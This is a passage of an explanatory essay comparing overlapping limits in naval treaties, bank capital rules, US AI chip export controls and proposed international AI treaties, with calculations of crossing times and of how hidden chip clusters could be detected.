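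The gun limit was only a partial backup. It barred *Gorizia* from carrying a battleship's guns but did not restrict its armour. It also capped the size of a cruiser's guns but not their number, so Italy could have used the 1,683 extra tons for more 8-inch guns. The limit may not have affected Italy's choice of guns, since its navy may not have wanted larger ones on a cruiser.

Italy probably chose to cheat on tonnage because it was harder to check than gun calibre, which doesn't depend on what a ship is carrying. The treaties used a "standard" displacement that left out fuel and water. A later treaty, from 1936, described a ship with its crew and stores aboard but "without fuel, lubricating-oil, fresh water or ballast water of any kind", according to the National Library of New Zealand. A ship at sea is never in that state. Fully loaded, *Gorizia* displaced 14,301 tons, so a foreign observer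 who estimated its weight from how deep it sat in the water would have had to subtract about 2,600 tons for what it was carrying. That was more than the amount by which the ship exceeded the limit.

The limit per ship and the limit on total tonnage shared this weakness because both relied on the same displacement figures. Italy was allowed 60,000 tons of aircraft carriers. If it had understated their displacement by the same proportion as *Gorizia*'s, it could have built 70,000 tons while appearing to respect both limits. A false displacement figure did not affect the third limit, on guns.

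The 1922 treaty also defined only ships of more than 10,000 tons as aircraft carriers, so a smaller carrier did not count towards the total and could carry guns as large as a cruiser's. Article 4 of the 1930 London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, barred carriers of 10,000 tons or less from mounting any gun above 6.1 inches.

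### Risk weights and the leverage ratio

A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners would lose before depositors and other creditors lost anything. Regulators set a minimum, and their main test compares capital with risk-weighted assets. Each asset counts at a percentage that depends on its risk, so a government bond might count at zero and a business loan at its full value. Large banks supply some of the risk estimates themselves, and a bank that understates its risk can pass with less capital. A second test, the leverage ratio, compares capital with total assets, regardless of risk.

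Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, made up of $40 billion of government bonds with a risk weight of zero and $60 billion of loans with a weight of 100 percent. If the regulator requires capital of 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, the bank needs $4.8 billion. If the bank reports a weight of 50 percent for its loans, it needs only $2.4 billion, and losing 4 percent of the loans would use up all of that capital. With a leverage requirement of 3 percent of total assets, the bank would need at least $3 billion whatever weights it reported, which would be enough to survive the loss.

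The table repeats the calculation for stricter leverage requirements. The last column shows the value of bonds an honest bank could exchange for loans before it needed more capital. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Leverage requirement | Capital if the bank is honest | Capital if it halves its risk weights | Saved by misreporting | Bonds an honest bank could exchange for loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
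| None | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 3 percent | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 4 percent | 4.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 percent | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 6 percent | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 15 |

The fourth column illustrates the argument in Blum's *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction* (2008). Basel II was the international agreement on bank capital then in force. In Blum's model, required capital depends on the risk banks report, and supervisors have limited power to identify or punish dishonest banks. Under those conditions, a leverage ratio may be necessary to make banks report truthfully, for two reasons.

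One reason is limited liability. When a bank has little capital, its owners keep the profits if a gamble succeeds, but other people bear most of the loss if it fails. Understating risk appeals to the owners because it lets them run the bank with so little of their own money at stake, and a leverage ratio forces them to put in more. The other reason is that a supervisor who later catches the bank understating its risk can take only what the owners still have in it, so a fine does little to deter a bank with almost no capital.

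This claim is stronger than the one for overlap in the Iran deal. The stock limit would have added months to Iran's breakout time whether or not Iran was honest about its centrifuges, but it gave Iran no particular reason to be honest. Blum's second limit, the leverage ratio, makes cheating on the first less profitable. But this result comes from a theoretical model, and the leverage ratio would not be needed for this purpose if supervisors could reliably catch and punish dishonest banks.

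It would still help with honest mistakes. A paper excerpted in Macrosynergy's *The unintended consequences of leverage ratio requirements for banks* says a central motivation for the international minimum leverage ratio of 3 percent is that banks and regulators may get the risk weights wrong, as they did before the financial crisis of 2007–09. The disputed output of Iran's IR-1 centrifuges posed the same problem.

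The last column of the table shows the objection to a strict leverage ratio. At 6 percent, the honest bank already holds enough capital for $75 billion of loans. It can sell $15 billion of safe bonds and lend the money, at more risk and more profit, without raising more capital. OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025) relies on this argument. These three agencies, the main American bank regulators, thought the leverage ratio had become the binding requirement too often and discouraged the largest banks from low-profit business such as dealing in US government bonds (Treasuries).

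The evidence on how banks behaved is mixed. In March 2020, when the Treasury market was under severe strain, the main dealers were reluctant to take on more Treasuries. The Federal Reserve responded by leaving Treasuries out of the leverage calculation for a year. But one critic of the new rule pointed out that banks and dealers had more than doubled their holdings of Treasuries relative to other assets over the previous decade, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the ratio discouraged them from holding Treasuries. Supporters answered that the government had issued far more debt than regulators expected when they set the ratio. Banks might have held even more Treasuries under a looser ratio, but neither side could show whether they would have.

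The regulators loosened it anyway, with effect from 1 April 2026.

| | Old leverage requirement | New leverage requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Parent companies of the largest banks | 5 percent | 3 percent plus half of a surcharge based on the company's importance to the financial system |
| Their deposit-taking subsidiaries | 6 percent | The same formula, with a maximum of 4 percent |

The Federal Reserve (2025) expected the total capital required of the parent companies to fall by less than 2 percent. It expected larger reductions at the subsidiaries but said the parents generally could not pay the freed capital out to shareholders.

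In the example, lowering the leverage requirement from 6 percent to 4 percent removes the bank's incentive to exchange bonds for loans, but misreporting, which previously saved the bank nothing, now saves it $0.8 billion. The regulators described the leverage ratio as a backstop to the risk-based test. Some critics replied that it should have an equal role, because the risk weights miss dangers such as losses on Treasuries when interest rates rise.

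Another commenter suggested leaving the leverage ratio alone and raising the risk-based requirement. Judging by the example, this could work. If the risk-based requirement rose from 8 to 10 percent and the leverage requirement stayed at 6 percent, the bank would need $6 billion under either test. It could not reduce that amount by misreporting, and every extra loan would require more capital. But banks with a larger share of loans would need more capital than they do now.

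### "Any threshold" and "all thresholds"

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Under the main control, a chip needed an export licence only if it exceeded thresholds for both processing performance and interconnect, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Interconnect matters because developers train large models on many chips at once. ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the interconnect threshold as 600 gigabytes per second.

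According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 chips to stay below the interconnect threshold so that it could legally sell them in China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, concluded that chips below the thresholds could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

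The second threshold had weakened the rule, because without it the A800 and H800 would have needed licences for their processing performance alone. When exceeding any one threshold triggers a rule, the limits overlap, and a chip designer has to stay under all of them to avoid it. If the rule applies only when every threshold is exceeded, staying under one is enough, so each added threshold gives designers another way to avoid the rule.

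The same holds for measurement errors. Each extra test makes a chip less likely to escape an "any threshold" rule, just as extra independent measurements would have made it harder for Iran to hide a breach. Under an "all thresholds" rule, each extra test makes escape more likely. The table gives the chance that a chip over every threshold escapes an "all thresholds" rule if each test independently misses it one time in ten.

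| Number of thresholds the chip must exceed | Chance of escape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent |
| 2 | 19 percent |
| 3 | 27 percent |
| 4 | 34 percent |

A designer can also choose to stay under whichever threshold requires the smallest sacrifice, as Nvidia did when it reduced interconnect speed and kept the processing power.

The Iran deal was an "any threshold" rule, since exceeding any one limit was a breach. If the deal had treated Iran as in breach only when it exceeded the limits on both its uranium stock and its centrifuges, Iran could have kept 10,000 kg of enriched uranium along with its 5,060 permitted centrifuges. It would then have been three to five months from having enough material for a bomb, without breaking any rule.

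Governments still write "all thresholds" rules because rules that apply when a product exceeds any one threshold catch more harmless products. If two tests each have a one in ten chance of wrongly flagging an ordinary chip, and they err independently, a rule that requires either flag catches 19 percent of ordinary chips, while a rule that requires both catches 1 percent. The 2022 rule used both designs. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* describes a lower tier that covered any chip exceeding either a modest performance threshold or an interconnect speed of 150 gigabytes per second. The restrictions on that tier were lighter, so including too many chips did less harm.

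### The 2023 repair

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect threshold. It measured chips by total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Under the new rule a data-centre chip fell into the most restricted group if it met either of these tests:

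- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of at least 5.92

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop buyers from combining many small chips into a system as powerful as one built from restricted chips. It also makes slowing a chip down less useful for avoiding the restrictions. A chip with a TPP of 4,700 passes the first test, but it must be larger than about 794 square millimetres to pass the second. That is close to the largest single chip factories can make.

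Removing the interconnect condition was enough to catch any chip that had escaped the 2022 rule only because of its slow interconnect. Such a chip already had a TPP of at least 4,800, the performance threshold that BIS carried over from that rule, according to the National Law Review. Officials said that the density test would capture the A800 and H800, Export Compliance Daily reported, but the test was aimed at the chips that designers might try next.

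The second test is itself an "all thresholds" rule, because a chip must meet both conditions, and this leaves gaps. A chip with a TPP just under 1,600 falls outside it at any density, and about ten such chips have the processing power of one H100. BIS closed part of the gap with a second, less restricted group for chips of intermediate performance and density, but a chip with a TPP of 2,300 and a density of 3 was in neither group.

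### Chip exports in 2026

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy of presuming that it would refuse licences for restricted chips going to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies for this review. A draft treaty on AI has also added a limit on memory.

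The word "and" has the opposite effect here from the one it had in 2022, because this rule grants a permission. Exceeding either ceiling disqualifies a chip, so in practice this is an "any threshold" rule.

It also limits the number of chips. An exporter may send China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. This cap rises with American sales, so it doesn't hold China to a fixed amount of computing power. An American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale has to test a sample from each shipment. The test makes it harder to misstate the chips' performance, but it doesn't help count them.

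All these thresholds apply to chips that are shipped, so none of them restrains a Chinese company that rents computing power from a data centre abroad. A commenter on the 2022 rule warned BIS about this, and in 2023 the agency replied that it was concerned too. It had also seen credible reports of Chinese companies buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and running them outside China. It began requiring licences for such sales that November, and in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, it reminded exporters that the requirement was still in force. Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad, and no number of thresholds on the chip itself could have prevented that.

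A rule on rented computing took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million (about 750 H100s). The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

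The new threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones taken together. Otherwise, an operator could have avoided it by splitting a large cluster between two buildings. But sites count as linked only if they share resources and work as a unified whole, so a customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of two unconnected data centres. Those would be less useful for one large training run than 1,400 in one place. The exporter needs a licence only if it knows how the data centre will use the chips.

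BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises affected companies, suggests that industry consider commenting in particular on the threshold and the method of adding linked sites together.

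## AI rules and proposals that already combine caps

Export controls limit who can buy or rent AI chips. Other American rules and several treaty proposals cover what people do with the chips. Most of these other rules and proposals set thresholds in more than one unit.

### What each unit restrains

Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s, each performing about 10^15 FLOP/s. Running at full speed for a year, they would perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A cap on the total number of chips limits that capacity but not how the country uses it. The country could use all of it to train one model, or train 300 models with 10^25 FLOP each.

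A cap on cluster size limits how fast any one model can be trained. If no cluster may exceed 10,000 H100s, the country has to divide its chips into ten clusters, and each can put about 3 × 10^26 FLOP into a model in a year. But the country's total capacity stays the same, and a developer who wants a larger model can continue the run for another year.

A cap on training compute limits the computation used to train one model, however long training takes. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would have to stop training the model after 116 days at full speed. The developer could then start on a new model, so this cap doesn't limit how many models a country trains.

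FLOP measure work done, as SWU do for enrichment. Inspectors in Iran could weigh and sample the resulting uranium, but nobody can measure a finished model to find out how much computation went into it. A cap on training compute therefore depends on developers' records or on monitoring the chips during training. A large cluster is much easier to detect than the amount of compute used in a training run, which is one reason to cap both cluster size and training compute.

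### Caps and triggers

A threshold can be a cap, which prohibits whatever exceeds it, or it can trigger a duty, such as reporting to the government or applying for a licence. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats training compute as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny.

The table below covers two American rules and three proposals for preventing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) aims to keep the world safe from extinction by AI for at least 20 years. *Chapter 8* of Keep the Future Human (2025) is by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute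 (MIRI), a California group that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. A dash means the scheme sets no figure.

| Rule or proposal | Training compute | Computing speed | Total chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Report above 10^26 FLOP | Report clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s | – |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025, never enforced) | Export licence for models above 10^26 FLOP | – | **Cap** of about 50,000 H100s per country for 2025–27 |
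| A Narrow Path | Licence above 10^25 FLOP, **cap** at 10^27 | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, **cap** at 10^19 | – |
| Aguirre | Report above 10^25 FLOP, **cap** at 10^27 | Report above 10^18 FLOP/s, **cap** at 10^20, both for running a model | – |
| MIRI | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, **cap** at 10^24 | Register clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | – |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the source of the figures for A Narrow Path, compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Only four set any numerical threshold. The fourth, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban training above 10^25 FLOP and sets no limit on speed. MIRI and Al Ramiah's group would both restrict chip production, but none of the thresholds the paper lists is a number of chips, the unit closest to a centrifuge.

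### Reporting and quotas in American rules

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s), but it did not cap either. According to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a cluster counted only if it was in a single data centre with networking of 100 gigabits per second. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

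Exceeding either threshold was generally enough to require a report. But Fenwick, a law firm, pointed out that under section 4.2(c)(iii), a model trained with 10^26 FLOP counted only if the developer had also used a cluster above the speed threshold. This clause, aimed at foreign customers of American cloud companies, had the same weakness as the "all thresholds" chip rule of 2022. A customer who trained on 50,000 H100s would have fallen outside the clause and still reached 10^26 FLOP in 23 days at full speed. Fenwick also warned that developers were learning to train across several data centres, which might let them build frontier models without owning a reportable cluster. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same figures.

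The AI Diffusion Rule capped chip imports for each country in its middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), each of these countries could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count towards the cap.

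*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes how the rule also used a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP to identify "controlled models". Exporting the unpublished weights of such a model (the numbers that training adjusts) would have required a licence. The chip quota limited what a country could train, and the licence requirement limited which trained models it could import. Neither would have been a very good backup for the other. A country that evaded its quota could have trained a model at home without importing any weights. Even a country that kept to its quota could have put all 50,000 chips in one cluster and passed 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks.

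*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a different link between chips and training compute. States would regulate AI developers according to how much compute they used, and an international agency would certify each state's regulation. A state without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The import ban would penalize states that failed to enforce the training rules, though a state that lost its certificate would presumably keep the chips it already had.

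A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning cite April 2025 estimates that two publicly available models were above 10^26 FLOP and about 30 were above 10^25, the level at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. They expected 45 to 148 models above 10^26 and 103 to 306 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Under a reporting rule, this growth means more paperwork, but a cap at the same level would have prohibited all the new models. The paper also considers a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far, which would cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. That could work as a trigger but not as a cap, because it would rise whenever someone did a larger training run.

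### The three proposed bans

A Narrow Path caps training compute at 10^27 FLOP and speed at 10^19 FLOP/s. The speed cap is much tighter. Aguirre noted in 2025 that 10^27 FLOP was more than anyone had used to train a model. But 10^19 FLOP/s is about the speed of 10,000 H100s, and companies were already running data centres with more than 100,000. The plan would have left the largest models of the time legal but made developers train them far more slowly.

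ControlAI, the group behind the plan, doesn't think limiting data centres is enough. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new American data centres because developers could still build dangerous AI. They want governments to prohibit superintelligence itself. A construction ban would in effect cap only total capacity, and only in one country, at whatever level had already been built.

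Aguirre's figures look much like those in A Narrow Path, but his speed limit applies to running a finished model. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define this speed as the computation used to produce a model's next output, divided by the time since its previous output. For a model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on. A model that exceeded either cap would be illegal, so the proposal is an "any threshold" rule.

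A separate requirement covers training clusters. Any set of chips linked at high speed and capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The threshold is formally a trigger, but a strong one, because the chips stop if the governor does not renew permission.

Aguirre also counts more computation than most rules do. His total for a model includes preparing the data and any later fine-tuning. If a small model learned from the output of a large one, the small model's total also includes training the large one. The total excludes trial models that people looked at and discarded.

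His footnotes equate 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. A B200 matches ten H100s only if it works on 4-bit numbers while the H100s work on 16-bit ones, so a treaty would have to specify how to count operations on numbers of different lengths. MIRI's draft counts an operation at its 16-bit equivalent or as one operation, whichever gives the higher total, and it compares chips by TPP, which already adjusts for bit length.

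MIRI's thresholds are far lower than the others. Its cap of 10^24 FLOP is a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the cap would cost about a million dollars. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty, which made navies scrap dozens of capital ships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have.

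A developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and either side could refuse. No approval would be needed below 10^22 FLOP. Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in registered facilities open to inspection.

The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise. Very few individuals own that many, so hobbyists would not break the rule by accident, but Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. A treaty text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the same limit, and its *Article II* notes that this is twice the limit the book called clearly safe.

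The registration rule has the same advantage as the Iran deal's limit on sites. An unregistered cluster above the limit is a breach whatever it is doing, so inspectors who find one don't have to prove how many FLOP it has performed. The draft also defines a cluster more broadly than Biden's order did. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on the same task. The order counted chips together only if they were in one data centre and had fast links.

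### Crossing time

Crossing time is how long a cluster of the largest permitted size would need to exceed the cap on training compute:

Crossing time = training cap in FLOP / cluster speed in FLOP/s

For A Narrow Path, 10^27 divided by 10^19 is 10^8 seconds, or 3.2 years. The table gives this time for each pair at full theoretical speed. Only A Narrow Path caps the speed of training clusters, so the last column shows what each time measures.

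| Scheme | Cluster size in H100s | Crossing time | What happens at the end of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | About 100,000 | 12 days | The developer has to report the model |
| A Narrow Path | About 10,000 | 3.2 years | A run on the largest legal cluster becomes illegal |
| Aguirre | About 100,000 | 116 days | A run becomes illegal, if its cluster is no faster than the cap on running a model |
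| MIRI | 16 | 2.0 years | A run on the largest unregistered cluster becomes illegal |

Scher and colleagues chose their two thresholds with this calculation in mind. On 16 H100s, a developer could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the cap, which they call "somewhat impractical". MIRI adds that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and might be detected. Aguirre seems to have paired his lower thresholds similarly, since he says a cluster running at 10^18 FLOP/s would take several months to reach 10^25 FLOP.

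MIRI's two years cannot be compared directly with the 3.2 years of A Narrow Path, because MIRI's draft limits only unregistered clusters. The nearest equivalent in A Narrow Path is a cluster just too small to need a licence, with about 100 H100s. Such a cluster would take 317 years to reach that plan's cap of 10^27 FLOP but only 116 days to reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, so MIRI's draft is much stricter in absolute terms.

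However, MIRI's draft allows a cluster of any size inside a registered facility. One with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours. With no limit on cluster size there, inspectors, and eventually controls built into the chips, would have to prevent this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that leaving so many chips in existence makes the breakout time too short. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They chose the more permissive version so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement.

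### How far the comparison with breakout time holds

Crossing time is the closest equivalent in AI rules to breakout time. Each is an amount of work divided by the speed at which the permitted machines can do it, and each combines limits in different units into a single period. As with breakout time, negotiators could trade one limit for the other, because halving both the permitted cluster and the training cap leaves the crossing time the same. Several differences make crossing time a looser measure, though.

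Breakout time ran from when Iran broke the rules until it had enough uranium for a bomb, whereas crossing time runs from the start of a training run until the developer breaks the cap. Under A Narrow Path, a licensed company could train one model for three years without exceeding either cap, and other governments would have no grounds for complaint until the three years were up.

About 25 kg of highly enriched uranium is enough for a bomb, whoever makes it, but nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a dangerous AI. MIRI acknowledges that adopting its thresholds would be a gamble that 10^24 is not enough. If the true figure were 10^25, a violator with 16 H100s would need another 18 years after crossing the cap. If it were 10^23, the same cluster could reach it in 73 days, long before crossing any threshold except the monitoring one.

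The figure also falls over time, which the physics of enrichment does not allow for uranium. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train when the treaty began would take about 1.1 × 10^23 two years later, and 16 H100s could train it in 81 days. MIRI's draft would therefore also ban much research into better algorithms, which is probably its most controversial provision.

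Existing models resemble a stock of enriched uranium because most of the training, like most of the enrichment, is already done. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had been published for anyone to download, so no treaty could recover them all. MIRI's draft therefore sets a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of old models, which 16 H100s would reach in 73 days. Models are also easy to copy, unlike uranium. A second bomb requires another 25 kg, whereas a violator who has trained one dangerous model can run as many copies as the available chips allow.

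The assumption that chips run at full speed matters less. Real training runs are slower, which lengthens the crossing time, but developers can shorten it by using 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. MIRI's calculation assumes 8-bit numbers and chips working at half their full speed, so the two adjustments cancel out. With 8-bit numbers at full speed, the crossing time would fall from two years to one.

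### MIRI's memory limit

In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a third measure, memory. Under its definition, a cluster also has to be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Five months earlier, Scher and colleagues had considered memory and decided that it mattered less than speed.

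The change addressed the difficulty of proving a violation. The original draft already prohibited secretly using chips at different sites together, but an owner caught with one small cluster could deny that it was part of anything larger. MIRI estimates that the new limit would nearly double a violator's costs and force them to use five times as many sites.

Because exceeding either limit is enough, the amendment can only bring more clusters under the rule. Nvidia's H200 has the same speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. An owner could keep 16 H200s unregistered under the old definition but only nine under the new one. Those nine would need about 3.6 years to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP. The drawback is that someone with ten H200s would now have to register them even if they had no interest in training large models.

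### Units in the proposals of 2026

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends Plan A, a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending the plan, lists its rules on hardware. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and anyone reselling chips would need permission. Data centres that train AI would publish the size of their training runs. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely.

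The plan therefore tracks both chips and training compute. It also includes a compute ceiling that all the companies share and that rises over time, but the essay gives no figure for it, so a crossing time can't be calculated. According to the essay, training a single frontier model on ordinary electronics would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. If production of these seemed likely to roughly double, the plan suggests either limiting it through tradable permits or redesigning the chips so that they can't train AI.

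Plan A is also more relaxed than MIRI about the number of chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that more computing power is good as long as the two countries are cooperating, and that they should prepare in advance to control it if the deal breaks down. Each new chip would shorten the time available once cooperation ended, which is the same difficulty that Iran's stored centrifuges posed. A critic objected in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan details how governments would see all the computing but has no procedures for deciding what to do. The Iran deal had such procedures, but the remaining parties still took six months to start using them.

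According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration finished a "voluntary framework" for AI developers in early August 2026 but did not publish it. The think tank says the framework covers general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones available today. That definition is based on ability and mentions neither chips nor FLOP. MIRI would also prefer to limit ability, but points out that developers can measure it only after training the model.

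## Which failures one AI cap can cover for another, and which defeat them all

MIRI's draft treaty limits cluster size and training compute, and tracks the chip supply. We can apply the single-failure test to it, as we did to the Iran deal, by assuming that one limit fails while the others hold and calculating the time left.

### When one cap fails

If everyone complies, the largest cluster allowed outside registered facilities is 16 H100s, which would take 730 days to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP. The table repeats the calculation for larger numbers of chips, ignoring any time lost to slow connections between sites.

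| What fails | H100s working on the run | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 730 days |
| An owner hides a cluster ten times the limit | 160 | 73 days |
| An owner secretly links 100 sites of legal size | 1,600 | 7.3 days |
| A state hides a whole data centre | 10,000 | 28 hours |
| A registered facility trains a model in secret | 100,000 | Under 3 hours |

Losing the cluster limit can be much worse than losing the centrifuge limit was. Iran had less than four times as many centrifuges as the deal let it run, so even after bringing them all back, it would have needed 2.8 months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. A data centre with 10,000 H100s is 625 times the limit for an unregistered cluster, and a training cap can't slow it if nobody knows it exists.

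A low training cap helps indirectly, because it limits how much finished training a cheater can build on. The limit on Iran's uranium stock worked the same way. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 10^25 FLOP, and someone with 160 hidden H100s continues training the largest legal model. The remaining work would take 658 days with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but only 73 days with a cap of 9 × 10^24. This protection is weaker in practice, because people can still download models that developers trained well past the cap before the treaty.

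The cluster limit is a stronger backup for the training cap. A developer with 16 H100s that ignored the training cap would need 20 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. But the draft sets no size limit inside registered facilities, where a false report could hide a very large run. A developer with 1,000 H100s could declare a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which takes about 11 days, but run it for 105 days and use ten times the declared compute.

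Inspectors would catch this only if they measured chip use separately. A power meter would show the chips were busy for 105 days, but the developer could say the chips spent most of that time answering customers' questions. To disprove that, inspectors would also need evidence of what the chips were computing.

### Finding hidden chips

Counting chips could catch some ways around the cluster limit. Linking 100 small sites takes 1,600 H100s, which would have cost about $50 million in 2025, and a purchase that large leaves records. But under MIRI's draft, governments would only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of chips outside registered facilities. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip but decided against it, partly because they expected few H100s to remain unaccounted for once governments had listed the large clusters.

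Figures from Koopmanschap and Barten make that look optimistic. They use data from Epoch AI, a research group that had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch, which looked only for large sites, had found the buildings that house 15 percent of them.

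A register would have to be extremely accurate to back up MIRI's cap. If the missing chips were H100s, a million of them working together would reach 10^24 FLOP in 17 minutes. For that to take a year, the register could miss no more than 32 chips, or about one in 630,000. Preventing a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year is easier, but the register could still miss only about 3,200 chips.

Inspectors would therefore also have to look for the sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment that stands out on a building of its size. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

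These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors couldn't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The smallest of these could reach 10^26 FLOP in under four months at full speed.

New chips are much easier to track. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory to a registered facility, they would have to search only for chips that already existed when the treaty began. That search would still be hard, but the number of chips to find would stop growing.

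### One quantity behind three caps

The caps on chips, cluster size and training compute all restrict parts of the same calculation:

Training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

If inspectors work out a developer's training compute from a false chip count, both figures will be wrong, and inspectors can't check either against the finished model. The two figures are independent only if they're based on evidence from different sources, such as sales records, electricity meters and records of what the chips computed.

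Suppose an operator declares 1,000 H100s and says it is only running finished models for customers. If it has 1,200, the electricity meter should read about a fifth too high. If it has 1,000 and is training a model on them, the chip count and the meter may both look normal, but traffic between the chips can reveal the training.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested limits on the data sent between two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. In one comparison, training sent about a gigabyte a second between the machines, while running a finished model sent about ten kilobytes a second, 100,000 times less. Machines training one model must keep combining the changes each makes to it, whereas copies serving customers can work separately. A limit of one megabyte a second made training impractically slow but left enough bandwidth for generating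 text, images and video.

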